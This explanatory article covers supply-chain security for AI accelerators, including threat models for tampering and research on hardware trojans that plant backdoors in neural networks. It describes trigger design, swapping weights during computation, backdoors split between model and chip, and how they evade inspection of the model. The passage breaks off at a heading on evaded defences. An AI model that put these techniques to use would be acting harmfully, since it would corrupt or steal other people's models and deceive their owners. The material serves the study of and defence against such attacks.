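# Hardware supply-chain security for AI accelerators, and why hardware is considered a lower risk than pre-trained model weights

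## How an AI accelerator is designed, made and delivered

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells for data centres and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. The hardware supply chain is all the companies and steps that take a chip from design to an installed, running server. Any of those companies could in principle alter the product. Hardware supply-chain security is the effort to prevent such alterations or, failing that, to detect them.

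The model that runs on the accelerator comes by a different route. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. They are stored as ordinary data, and 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. Most organisations cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they reuse or adapt a pre-trained model, one that another party has trained and that they can often simply download. Weights can carry hidden behaviour much as a chip can carry hidden circuitry. The chip is commonly considered the safer of the two, largely because of how chips are designed and made.

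The market for AI accelerators is large and dominated by a few companies. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, more than double the year-earlier figure. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, focuses on five designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's chips alone provide over 60% of that capacity.

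Unit numbers are harder to establish because companies rarely publish them. Virtue Market Research, a seller of market reports, put AI chips at fewer than 20 million of the roughly 1.05 trillion chips due to ship in 2025. That figure is uncertain, but its order of magnitude is plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips sold by about the start of 2026 had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, NVIDIA's standard data-centre GPU of 2023 and 2024. Newer chips count as more than one H100 each.

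### From design code to layout

An AI accelerator, such as a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, launched in 2024, starts as a specification of what the chip should do and how fast. Engineers turn the specification into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code describes what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. The company that designs the chip is usually "fabless", meaning that it owns no factory. NVIDIA was the largest fabless company by revenue in 2025 and Broadcom the second largest, according to TrendForce's *AI Compute Demand Drives 44% YoY Growth* (2026).

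Chip designers buy IP cores, which are ready-made blocks of circuit design, from other companies for standard functions rather than designing every part of a chip themselves. The blocks that SemiWiki lists as in demand for data-centre chips mostly move data. They include connections to the rest of the server, links between chips, Ethernet, and memory controllers. An IP core may come as code that the buyer's engineers can read, or as a finished physical layout that they place in the chip design. Design & Reuse's *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high* (2025) valued this market at $8.5 billion in 2024, with 75% going to four vendors: Arm, Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave.

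Specialised design software then turns the code into something a factory can make. Three companies dominate that software. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at over 85%. Their programs work in a fixed order:

- Synthesis takes in the code and puts out a network of logic gates, picked from a library of small standard circuits that suit the chosen factory's process.
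- Place-and-route takes in that network, gives every gate a position and runs billions of wires between them. This takes two to three months and dozens of attempts.
- The final checks take in the resulting geometry and test whether signals arrive on time, whether power reaches every part, whether the shapes obey the factory's rules, and whether the drawing still matches the circuit it came from.

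The design process produces the layout, a set of files containing the chip's final geometric drawing. Sending these files to the factory is called tape-out. Getting from the first code to tape-out takes 12 to 24 months on recent manufacturing processes.

A modern chip's layout is too complex to check by eye. Kundojjala and colleagues give 50 to 200 billion transistors for a modern flagship chip and more than 25,000 design rules for a 3-nanometre-class factory process. *AI for Microelectronics Security*, by Tehranipoor and Farahmandi, gives 208 billion transistors for Blackwell. Engineers stopped laying out whole chips by hand several generations ago. They trust the layout because software produced it and other software, often from the same three vendors, compared it with the code.

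Kundojjala and colleagues attribute 60 to 70% of design time to verification, the work of showing that a design behaves as its specification requires. Engineers simulate the circuit on billions of test inputs. For a flagship AI chip, they also run the design for six to twelve months on emulators, large machines that imitate the chip before it is made. The expense is easy to justify because a mistake that forces a second attempt costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the chip by six to twelve months. A set of masks, the stencils from which the factory prints the chip, costs about $40 million. Verification is meant to find errors, and it may not find something that a skilled person has hidden on purpose.

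### Who designs, and what they still buy

Designing accelerators used to be a job for chip companies. Now Google (the TPU), Amazon (Trainium), Microsoft (Maia) and Meta (MTIA) each run several chip programmes, and Tesla designs chips for driving and for training. By the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing capacity than any other owner, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs. Epoch AI expected Google to sell TPUs to outside customers in 2026, including the AI developer Anthropic.

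Cloud companies decide the architecture of their "in-house" chips, which sets them apart from rivals, and buy in much of the rest. They license the same design software and many of the same IP cores as other chip designers. They also hire design houses, chiefly Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip and GUC, which hold software licences on their clients' behalf and take designs through to tape-out. Google pays Broadcom and similar partners for its finished TPUs, so at least one more company stands between Google's engineers and the factory than in NVIDIA's case. Outside companies also manufacture the chips, supply the memory and do most of the assembly. Designing its own accelerator therefore gives a company detailed knowledge of what the chip should contain, but it still depends on its suppliers to deliver a chip that matches.

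### Masks, wafers and packages

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry or a specialist mask maker turns the layout files into masks, one for each layer of the chip. Machines project each mask's pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, then etch away or deposit material where the light fell. They repeat this for dozens of layers over several months. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical bare chips, or dies.

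TSMC of Taiwan dominates the foundry industry. It took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung took 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share at 73% and names Blackwell among the products keeping its production lines in heavy use. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to reach only 44% this year, but uses a broader definition of the industry that includes companies making chips to their own designs. All three figures cover phone processors, display drivers and many other products besides AI chips, so they probably understate how much the leading accelerators depend on TSMC.

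Before the wafer is cut, test equipment touches fine probes to each die, feeds in electrical patterns and compares the responses with the expected ones. Defective dies are rejected, though some with small faults are sold with the faulty parts switched off. Either the foundry or a specialist test company does this work, and the remaining dies are tested again after packaging. These tests are designed to detect manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire or a transistor that will not switch.

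Packaging used to mean putting a die in a protective case with metal contacts. It has become a demanding step for accelerators because the processor needs memory very close by. That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies joined by vertical wires. TSMC's method, CoWoS, sets tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a slab of silicon that holds the wiring between them. The result is a single component, which most people would call "the chip". Zeng gives TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity as 125,000 wafers. SemiMedia notes that when TSMC runs short, AI orders go to packaging subcontractors such as ASE and SPIL. One designer's product may therefore pass through more than one company's plants.

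Only three companies supply HBM in quantity. SK hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK hynix had 64%. The order may since have changed. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung's HBM sales passed those of SK hynix in the third quarter. Each stack also has a base die that contains logic as well as wiring, and a foundry may make that part, so the memory has its own small supply chain within the accelerator's.

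### Boards, firmware and racks

The packaged accelerator next goes to an electronics manufacturer, which solders it to a circuit board along with power regulators, connectors and small storage chips. The storage chips hold firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls it. Network cards, power supplies and the main board have firmware too. The designer or board maker writes the firmware and the factory loads it, but the owner can replace it later, and data-centre operators routinely do so to fix bugs. Firmware is therefore the one part of the hardware that can change without physical access after leaving the factory. NVIDIA and other leading chip firms build in checks meant to ensure that only approved software loads.

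A server board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own processor, firmware and usually its own network connection. An operator can use it to switch the machine on and off, read its temperatures and install new firmware remotely, even when the main processors are off. A data centre with tens of thousands of servers would be very hard to run without BMCs. Whoever controls a BMC also has a great deal of power over the machine, and its maker is usually neither the accelerator's designer nor the foundry.

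Server makers assemble boards, processors, cooling and network equipment into a working system. Some, like Dell, sell under their own brand, while contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build to a customer's order. The unit of sale has grown. The *Business* chapter of NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal year 2026 describes data-centre products that typically ship as modules, subsystems or entire racks. One liquid-cooled Blackwell rack connects 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Each GPU has 208 billion transistors, so the rack's GPUs alone contain about 15 trillion.

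From there, the equipment seldom goes straight to the buyer. NVIDIA's immediate customers include board makers, distributors and contract manufacturers, which resell it. In *Segment Information*, NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan traced to end customers in the United States and Europe. Most of the physical supply chain is in Asia, though NVIDIA says it is expanding into the United States and Latin America. Data-centre staff install the rack, connect it, update its firmware and run trial workloads before anyone copies a model's weights onto the machine.

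At a low count, about ten companies help supply one Blackwell rack: the designer, its software vendors, an outside IP vendor, the foundry, a memory maker, a board or server manufacturer, the BMC's maker and a distributor. Each of these companies has its own suppliers.

Records of who has held a chip can also be incomplete. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, found that exporters and US officials cannot reliably tell who has an AI chip once it has gone abroad. It describes a smuggling case in which a trader set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. The paper is about export control, but people who buy accelerators from a broker have a related problem, since the broker may be unable to show where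 the chips have been.

### Tampering, flaws and shortages

Tampering means a deliberate change to a chip, its design, its firmware or the board around it that the buyer does not know about and has not agreed to. The change could come from an intruder, a dishonest employee, or the supplier itself as a matter of policy. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read private data. The government announced this feature and buyers could refuse the chip because of it, so it was not tampering, but the same circuit would be tampering if the seller did not disclose it.

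Accidental flaws are far more common than deliberate ones. In June 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that trouble synchronising signals had delayed SK hynix's mass production of HBM4, the newest generation of stacked memory, to the third quarter. Everyone involved wanted to find the cause, whereas a tamperer will choose a change that the tests for ordinary faults don't detect. Attackers can also exploit an honest mistake once they find it. A careful saboteur would try to make a deliberate change look like a mistake, so an investigator who finds a suspicious circuit may never learn whether it was intentional.

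Supply interruptions are a separate concern, though they get most of the public attention. TrendForce described TSMC's lines for the chips in AI servers as fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, and an earthquake, a blockade or a new export rule could make accelerators even scarcer. Scarcity doesn't change the chips themselves, but it may indirectly increase the risk of tampering, because buyers who cannot get accelerators from the manufacturer's usual partners may turn to brokers and end up with hardware whose history they cannot check.

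## Who could tamper with an accelerator, where, and what they would gain

A threat model can help a buyer who cannot trace an accelerator's history work out who could have altered it and why. Security engineers use it to set out the attacker, the part of the supply chain the attacker can reach, what the attacker knows about the target, and what the attacker wants. Thousands of people work on or handle a chip before it reaches a data centre, but very few of them could alter it in a way that would benefit them.

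Much of the research concerns hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. A trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, what it does once active. Hensoldt Cyber's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of electronics supply chains, gives a radio signal, a rare input, a count of clock cycles and a sensor reading as examples of triggers. An attacker can instead change the firmware or add a part to the board, which usually takes much less skill.

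### Who has access, and what they know

A dishonest engineer at the chip designer can write directly into the design code. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), guidance for US military programmes that use custom chips, rates access through any single American without a security clearance as "available", the easiest of its three grades. It gives the same grade to any internet-connected network, whatever its other protections, so an outsider who steals the engineer's login could tamper with the design about as easily as the engineer could.

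The engineer still has to know enough to make the change work. AKAOMA's *CAPEC-539 ASIC With Malicious Functionality* reproduces an entry from a public catalogue of attack methods kept by MITRE, an American research non-profit. According to the entry, the attacker needs advanced knowledge of the chip and working knowledge of the surrounding system and the manufacturer's development environment. On a chip as complex as Blackwell, most engineers know one area well and the rest only in outline. MITRE rates this kind of attack low in likelihood and high in severity.

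Chip designers deliberately build suppliers' IP cores into their chips. A supplier knows its own core thoroughly but may know little about the rest of the chip. That may be enough to tamper with an accelerator, because many of the cores on sale move data. A malicious memory controller, for example, would handle every weight the chip reads from memory. A vendor of design software could reach many more products, but its program would have to find the right circuit in a design the vendor's engineers had never seen, alter it, and get the change past the final checks.

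The foundry works from the layout and doesn't need the design code, so its engineers would have to work out from the geometry what each region does before they could change it usefully. An accelerator's arithmetic units repeat thousands of times, which probably makes them easier to find than most circuits. One rogue employee with access to the masks could swap in an altered mask, which would print the change on every wafer made with it. State pressure makes the foundry a more serious concern, because a government can lend engineers, pay for the work and threaten anyone who talks. It also makes a packaging plant a more serious concern, because staff there handle the memory stacks and the wiring that joins them to the processor.

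Shippers and server makers handle the chip after it is made, so they cannot change its transistors, but they can replace a component, add one, or load different firmware. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) covers this kind of alteration before the customer takes delivery. Unlike foundry workers, shippers and server makers often know who the customer is, for example from the address on the crate. A foundry worker cannot tell which of a million identical dies will go to a particular AI company. The NSA grades even the shipping methods approved for Secret and Top Secret material as "difficult" but not impossible points of access, and most servers travel by ordinary freight.

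The chip vendor's own government is the remaining possible attacker. The NSA writes for American buyers and does not consider the United States as an attacker, but it counts "a foreign-owned company servicing part of the supply chain" as a point of access. To a buyer in India or France, NVIDIA and Google are foreign-owned companies. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu et al., 2024), a review of attacks on AI systems, lists the hardware manufacturer among the parties that a user has to trust, with access to both the design and the manufacturing supply chain. A government that can compel the manufacturer gets all of that access. It also avoids a difficulty that every other attacker faces, because if the vendor adds the circuit to its own design, comparing the finished chip with that design will find no discrepancy.

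### Attacks on the memory, the chip and the design

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2025), an MIT-led survey, sorts attacks on accelerators into three scenarios by how much of the hardware the owner can still trust. It focuses on accelerators that run trained models, whose weights stay fixed.

In the off-chip scenario, the owner can trust the accelerator but not the separate memory chips or the wires to them. An attacker with physical access can chill a memory chip, move it to another machine and read the data it still holds. An attacker who can only run software on the machine may be able to use Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly accesses certain rows of memory until bits in neighbouring rows flip. One team that Lee and colleagues cite used it to flip about 20 bits of a model's weights in 100 seconds or less. High-bandwidth memory reduces this exposure because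 it sits in the same package as the processor, leaving no external memory bus to probe. Some security designs for GPUs therefore treat it as trusted, which also requires trusting the packaging plant.

In the on-chip scenario, the attacker can partly observe or influence the accelerator while it runs. The accelerator's power consumption and radio emissions vary with the data it processes, so measuring them can reveal something about the model. Disturbing the clock or power supply can make the accelerator miscalculate. Most of these attacks require someone to be next to the machine, but researchers have carried out a few remotely, for example through a software interface for monitoring power.

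Both of those scenarios assume that the factory built the chip faithfully. Lee and colleagues drop this assumption in their trojan scenario, in which someone has altered the circuit during design or manufacture. Only this scenario is a supply-chain attack by definition, but the other two can also involve the supply chain. For instance, a server maker who hides a probe on a circuit board provides the physical access that an off-chip attack needs.

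A trojan can also substitute for physical access. Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers from the weakest, who can only use a system remotely, to the strongest, who have the hardware in hand. If something in a user's request can trigger the trojan, an ordinary remote user who knows the trigger can cause faults that would otherwise require a laser or a soldering iron.

MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, has a two-sentence entry for hardware under "AI Supply Chain Compromise". MITRE writes that adversaries may disrupt or manipulate the hardware supply chain, and that AI models often run on specialised chips such as GPUs and TPUs. It labels the technique "Feasible" and the entries for AI software, data and models "Realized", which suggests that attackers have already used those other routes, while hardware remains a possibility. MITRE also notes that an attacker sometimes needs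 "secondary access" to complete an attack through a compromised component. This is probably the usual case for accelerators, given the attacker's goals.

### What an attacker would want

Intruders traditionally want to get into a network, gain higher privileges and copy files. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that AI systems give intruders reasons to manipulate the output instead, by slowing a system down, flooding it with false alarms or making it less accurate. They add that trojans in GPUs or TPUs could corrupt models, plant backdoors or extract information. They cite an earlier survey for this claim and describe no actual case.

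**Changing a model's outputs** requires the most knowledge. The attacker has to turn a change in arithmetic into a particular change in behaviour, such as a wrong label for one kind of image, while keeping everything else normal. The chip needs no transmitter, because the attacker only wants to alter the output. It generally does need to receive a trigger, which can arrive in ordinary input. Most of the accelerator trojans that Lee and colleagues review are activated by a rare data value or a chosen image, which assumes that the attacker has some control over the model's input. Anyone with an account has that control over a public chatbot, but a model that processes only a company's internal records may never receive the trigger. Trojans that are always active are rare, since ordinary tests would probably expose them.

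**Spoiling a training run** takes less knowledge and no outgoing signal. The trojan could start after a set number of clock cycles, or when it detects the pattern of work typical of training. But training partly corrects itself, because every step adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and Lee and colleagues note that accelerators used for training can often recover from corrupted bits. The saboteur has to cause damage that outlasts the corrections but isn't severe enough to make engineers stop the run and replace machines. Wasting a competitor's money may be easier than ruining its model, since a cluster that crashes twice a day is expensive even if every saved copy of the weights is sound.

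**Stealing weights or data** requires a channel to send them out of the accelerator. A trojan in an encryption chip only has to leak a key of 128 or 256 bits, which it could do through tiny changes in power consumption. A 140-gigabyte model is 1.12 trillion bits, which would take about 35 years to leak through a hidden channel at 1,000 bits per second. A network connection of one gigabit per second could carry the model in 19 minutes, but the accelerator normally reaches the network through other parts of the server, and operators can watch that traffic. A thief would do better to target the network card or the baseboard management controller, which has its own connection, or to have the trojan leak only the key to an encrypted copy of the weights. The thief would then need secondary access to get that copy. Prompts and answers are much smaller than weights, so stealing a few valuable conversations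 is more realistic than stealing the model.

**Disabling machines** requires almost no knowledge of the model, because a circuit that cuts the clock will stop any workload. Timing the failure is harder. To switch off a rival's data centres during a crisis, an attacker has to get a command to the chips, perhaps hidden in a firmware update or in data they process. Chips built to fail on a fixed date need no command, but the attacker has to choose the date years ahead and cannot call off the attack. The NSA classes this as a "blind" attack for that reason, and observes that blind attacks often hit far more devices than the attacker intended and are likely to be discovered. A foundry's government might accept that risk just before a war, but a criminal would have little apparent reason to.

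### The knowledge problem

Engineers design a chip before the models it will run exist, and they usually have no connection to the people who will train those models. Design and manufacture together take more than a year, and the accelerator is then used for years, often by many customers. Someone who alters the chip early on therefore does not know which of the numbers it processes will matter. This knowledge problem is one of the main obstacles to using a trojan for anything subtle.

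Knowing the model matters to an attacker because neural networks tolerate small errors well. Changing one bit of an encryption key makes everything encrypted with it come out wrong, but slightly changing one randomly chosen weight in a large model usually has no noticeable effect. A method described by Lee and colleagues instead calculates which bits of a model's weights most influence its errors. Flipping 10 to 20 of these bits was enough to reduce the model to guessing. But the method requires all the weights, the model's structure and its format in memory, none of which a circuit designer in 2024 had for a model trained in 2026.

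Encryption hardware is also easier to attack because attackers can rely on a published standard such as AES, which works the same way in every product. Neural networks have no such standard and differ in structure, numerical precision and which weights their developers have removed to reduce computation.

An attacker may lack knowledge of the chip as well as the model. Hensoldt Cyber divides trojans by whether the attacker must first work out how the chip functions. One of its examples sits in the part of a processor that decodes instructions and halts the machine when a particular sequence of instructions occurs. Building it requires a detailed understanding of the processor. Another example, which doesn't require this understanding, is a single logic gate attached to a randomly chosen wire that inverts the wire's signal when triggered. Anyone with access can insert it at any stage, but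 the damage is unpredictable, and the trojan may be easy to detect or never activate.

Attackers who tamper later in the supply chain can know more about which models the hardware will run. A server maker may have a good idea of the customer's plans, and someone who changes firmware in a running data centre can sometimes find out exactly which model is loaded. If anyone can download that model, the attacker has the weights too. In-house chips are a partial exception because Google, for example, designs TPUs with its own models in mind. Even at the design stage, an insider there could guess future workloads better than an engineer at a company that sells chips to many customers.

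An attacker who tampers with a chip before knowing which model it will run can still do crude damage. The chip's designer knows which number formats it supports, and some bits matter in nearly every model. Computers store fractional numbers in a form of scientific notation, and changing the top bit of the exponent can turn a small weight into an enormous one. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which disturbing 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced a model's accuracy, although the attackers had no prior knowledge of the model. The experiment used a reprogrammable chip, not a commercial accelerator. Not knowing the model mainly prevents precise attacks, and Trojan designers have looked for ways around this, such as letting the input carry the missing information.

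### What tampering would take at each step

The NSA grades attacks by how much access, technology and investment they require from a hostile state, and by how useful they are to it. The agency defines a minimal investment as up to about six person-years of expert work, and a large team as up to 50. Anything bigger has to be a national priority. Usefulness depends on the value of the effect and on "targetability", meaning how well the attacker can choose the victim, the moment and the result. Under this scheme, the attacks most worth guarding against are those that require little, have a valuable effect and can be precisely targeted.

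In August 2026 the agency added a catalogue of threats to application-specific chips, which ExecutiveGov reports has 18 categories. Rambus, which sells IP cores, says the catalogue covers everything from design requirements through bought-in blocks, design software and wafer manufacture to delivery and user documentation. According to Rambus, the accompanying guidance mainly addresses single-die packages and excludes firmware. Modern data-centre accelerators combine several dies in one package and depend on a great deal of firmware, so the guidance largely does not cover them.

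The table applies the NSA's measures of access and investment to the production of an accelerator. The placements are estimates, not NSA ratings, and they are for an attacker who wants a working, controllable effect. Causing random damage would take less investment at every step.

| Production step | Access needed | Resources needed | What the attacker must keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design code | One engineer, or an intruder on the designer's network | Small team, perhaps under six person-years | The change must survive code review and months of simulation |
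| Bought IP core | The supplier, or one of its engineers | Small team | Easier to hide in a finished layout than in readable code; other customers may examine the same block |
| Design software | The software vendor, or an intruder there | Large team, because the program must recognise and alter unfamiliar designs | The altered circuit must also pass checks by other vendors' tools |
| Masks and wafers | Staff with access to mask data, or managers under state orders | Large team to interpret the layout and fit in a circuit | Several employees may have to keep quiet; every chip from the altered mask is evidence |
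| Packaging and memory | A packaging plant, subcontractor or memory maker | Small team for a crude change, large for a working extra die | An added or substituted part is a physical object that an inspector could find |
| Boards and firmware | One employee at a board or BMC maker, or a stolen key for approving firmware | Small team | Investigators can copy firmware and compare it; an update may erase the change |
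| Shipping and resale | A few hours alone with the equipment | Small team, if the altered part is ready in advance | Seals, serial numbers and delivery times must look normal; few machines carry the change |
| Any step, on the orders of the vendor's government | Legal or political power over the vendor | Modest, since the vendor's engineers do the work | The engineers must stay silent for years; exposure could cost the vendor its foreign sales |

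## How a malicious circuit could change what a model does

An accelerator mostly multiplies and adds, so a hardware trojan's payload has to change numbers. The attacker has to find numbers that, when changed, will push the model towards a particular wrong answer.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as kinds of traffic sign. Its last layer gives each class a score, and the model picks the class with the highest score. A trojan can interfere with the weights, the activations or the final scores. Changing the scores takes the least circuitry, because a classifier with ten classes has only ten scores.

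The trigger has to be rare enough that ordinary tests never set it off, yet the attacker must be able to set it off at will. Suppose a circuit activates only on one particular pattern of 72 bits. Random data would match it about once in 4.7 × 10²¹ tries, so no tester would find it by luck. Real data isn't random, though. A photograph of clear sky repeats a few simple patterns thousands of times, so the attacker also needs a pattern that real images don't contain. A counter that fires after a set number of operations doesn't require such a pattern, but then the attacker cannot choose which input is affected.

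A trojan also has to be small, because extra circuitry takes up space, draws power and can slow the chip down. Recognising a sticker on a road sign in any light would take a separate neural network, which wouldn't fit in a trojan. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to do most of this work outside the trojan. Their methods differ mainly in how much the attacker has to know about the model and when they have to know it.

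### The first trojans, with the model wired into the chip

Clements and Lao (2018) presented *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* as the first work on the subject. They imagined a company that trains a network and sends it to an outside factory as a finished circuit design, possibly with the weights permanently wired in. An attacker at the factory would have the complete model but not its training or test data. In one example, the attacker makes a medical device misdiagnose selected patients to increase sales of a drug.

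The attacker chooses one image as the trigger and calculates what every neuron does when the network processes it. To find which neurons to alter, Clements and Lao adapted a technique from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misreads them. The technique originally found the pixels that most affect the network's answer, and they used it to find the neurons in a chosen layer that most affect it. A circuit would detect the internal state that the trigger image produces and push those neurons' outputs up or down.

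They tested the attack on two seven-layer networks, one that reads handwritten digits and one that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. It succeeded on 95 to 100% of trigger images, depending on the layer and the type of trigger. On the test images, the altered networks gave exactly the same answers as the originals. In the easiest case, the attacker had to change only about two of the 5,880 neurons (0.03%) in the digit network's fifth layer. The photograph network was harder to attack, with more than 200 altered neurons needed in its second layer, compared with fewer than 50 for the digit network.

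Clements and Lao ran the experiment entirely in software. They drew block diagrams of possible circuits but did not build one or measure how big it would be. Each trojan was also triggered by a single stored image, so it would not work for an attacker who wants to put the same sticker on many different road signs. The biggest gap is the attacker's knowledge, because a factory that makes data-centre accelerators has not seen the models they will run. The experiment showed that a few neurons can determine an answer, but not how someone altering a general-purpose chip could know which neurons those would be.

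### Swapping a few weights during the calculation

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) addresses the problem that an attacker may not know the model's weights. It mentions earlier trojans that respond to a specially altered input by bypassing the accelerator's calculation altogether. These trojans do not need the weights, because the input triggers them, but the attacker has to control the input closely. The paper's own solution is a trojan that the attacker programs after the chip is in use.

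The attack has four steps. Someone in the supply chain adds a dormant circuit, called a trojan, with space for a few replacement weights and a way to load them. After the chip is in a product, the attacker obtains the model that runs on it and works out which weights to change, which doesn't require the training data. The attacker then loads the new values into the trojan, for example through a remote update or during a visit to a repair workshop. From then on, the trojan substitutes the new values whenever the target model runs, and does nothing when the chip runs any other model. Different people can carry out the steps without knowing much about each other's work.

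The swap relies on the accelerator loading weights from memory in portions, because the chip cannot hold a whole model at once. The trojan compares the memory address of each portion with a short list. When an address matches, the trojan writes the attacker's values into the chip's internal buffer in place of the real ones. The accelerator then computes correctly with the altered weights, while the model file and the copy in main memory stay unchanged.

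#### How few weights are enough

A trojan can store only a few replacement weights, so the backdoor must change very few of them. Warnecke and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on German traffic signs. They wanted it to read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain square pattern appeared in the picture. To create the backdoor, they retrained only the final layer, using 30 photographs of stop signs they had taken in their own city and a penalty for changing weights.

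The number of weights the attack had to change depended heavily on the size of the square. Seven were enough for a 90% success rate when the square covered 6.25% of the image, but the attack needed 617 when the square covered only 1%. An earlier backdoor method, which lacked the penalty, needed 60 and 1,339 changes for the same sizes. An attacker who accepts a more visible sticker can therefore use a smaller circuit. In a face-recognition network whose final layer has more than ten million weights, five changes were enough, so the number does not necessarily grow with the model.

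Making as few changes to the weights as possible was a mistake because of quantisation. Accelerators often use this conversion to store weights as small whole numbers, and it fits all the weights onto one scale. One version of the penalty reduced the backdoor to two changes, but they were so large that they stretched the scale, and 43,739 weights, nearly the whole final layer, differed from the originals after conversion. A penalty that also discouraged large changes produced the backdoor with seven changes and avoided this problem.

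#### Results on a commercial accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues put the trojan into the DPU, a commercial accelerator that Xilinx (now part of AMD) supplies as an IP core. They ran the modified DPU on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. Researchers like FPGAs because they can test a new circuit in hours without paying a foundry to make a chip.

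Quantisation alone reduced the network's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%. The versions with a backdoor stayed at around 94%, so a user who measured accuracy on ordinary images would see nothing unusual. Quantisation also weakened the backdoor, and the seven changes no longer achieved a 90% success rate. Changing 30 weights, or 0.069% of the final layer, made the attack succeed on 78.15% of images that contained the trigger. Further changes raised the rate to about 83%, where it levelled off. An attacker trying to make a particular car miss a particular stop sign would therefore fail about one time in five. The trojan that changed 30 weights enlarged the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24% and added no delay.

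Inspecting the model does not reveal the trojan because the model is intact. The file's cryptographic fingerprint matches the original, and a program that scans the weights for backdoors finds none. Running the model on a different machine gives correct answers even when the trigger is present. The owner could run the same quantised model in software and compare many of its answers with the accelerator's. This would eventually reveal a discrepancy if the tests happened to include something close to the trigger, but it would not identify the trigger. Shuffling the order of the weights before sending them to the chip would probably disarm the trojan, since it could no longer locate its targets, but the owner would still not know it was there.

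This demonstration is more convincing than a simulation because the trojan worked in a product that customers use. However, Warnecke and colleagues loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. A fixed chip would need a hidden programming interface, which they did not build. A real attacker would have to hide that interface from everyone who examines the design and then reach it in each target machine. The researchers think states and multinational corporations could do this.

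They also argue that the trojan would carry over easily to fixed chips such as Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture. This is plausible for the swap, but finding the right weights could be harder. The DPU ran one model on a small board, so the model's weights stayed at known addresses. Data-centre software usually assigns memory when it loads a model, so the addresses may differ between runs.

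### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

A hardware trojan can be even simpler if part of the backdoor is in the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security in August 2026)SPLITS a backdoor this way. When the trigger appears, the model produces a large number internally but does not change its answer. The trojan in the chip only has to detect that number and then make the output wrong.

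The attacker alters the weights of one to three neurons so that they give unusually high activations when a three-by-three-pixel square appears in an image. Those activations have little effect on the rest of the network, which still classifies the image correctly. Because the altered neurons already detect the square, a circuit in the chip only has to check one bit of each one's activation, or the eight bits that show its rough size. If the values are high enough, a second circuit adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

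HAMLOCK describes an attack on specialised chips in phones, cars and small devices, and explicitly excludes commercial GPUs. It considers two kinds of victim. One downloads a pre-trained model that somebody has already altered and sends it to a dishonest manufacturer to be fitted to a chip. The other trains a clean model and sends it to the manufacturer, who alters it before delivery. In both cases the customer hands over the model, so the attacker knows all its weights. The attacker also has some sample images and controls both the circuit and the software that places the model on it.

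Amgain and colleagues tested a small digit reader and six other combinations of network and dataset. The largest dataset was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With the trojan active, the one-neuron version fooled the network on 100% of triggered images in every test. The version with three neurons in different layers, which is harder to find by examining the first layer, succeeded on 93% to 100% of them. Without the trojan, the same models gave the attacker's answer at most 0.6% of the time. The alterations reduced accuracy on clean images by no more than 2.8 percentage points. The attacker needs little data to prepare the three-neuron version, which reached 70% success in one test with five sample images.

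The circuits would add at most 0.1% to the area of the accelerators. They would add up to 3.4% to the power consumption of the most compact design, and 0.05% or less to that of the other two. These figures are estimates from design software set to an old 45-nanometre process, and nobody made the chip. Even the largest accelerator would cover less than three square millimetres, whereas a data-centre GPU covers hundreds. The trojan's size is fixed, so it would take up a smaller fraction of a larger chip.

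#### Which defences it evaded

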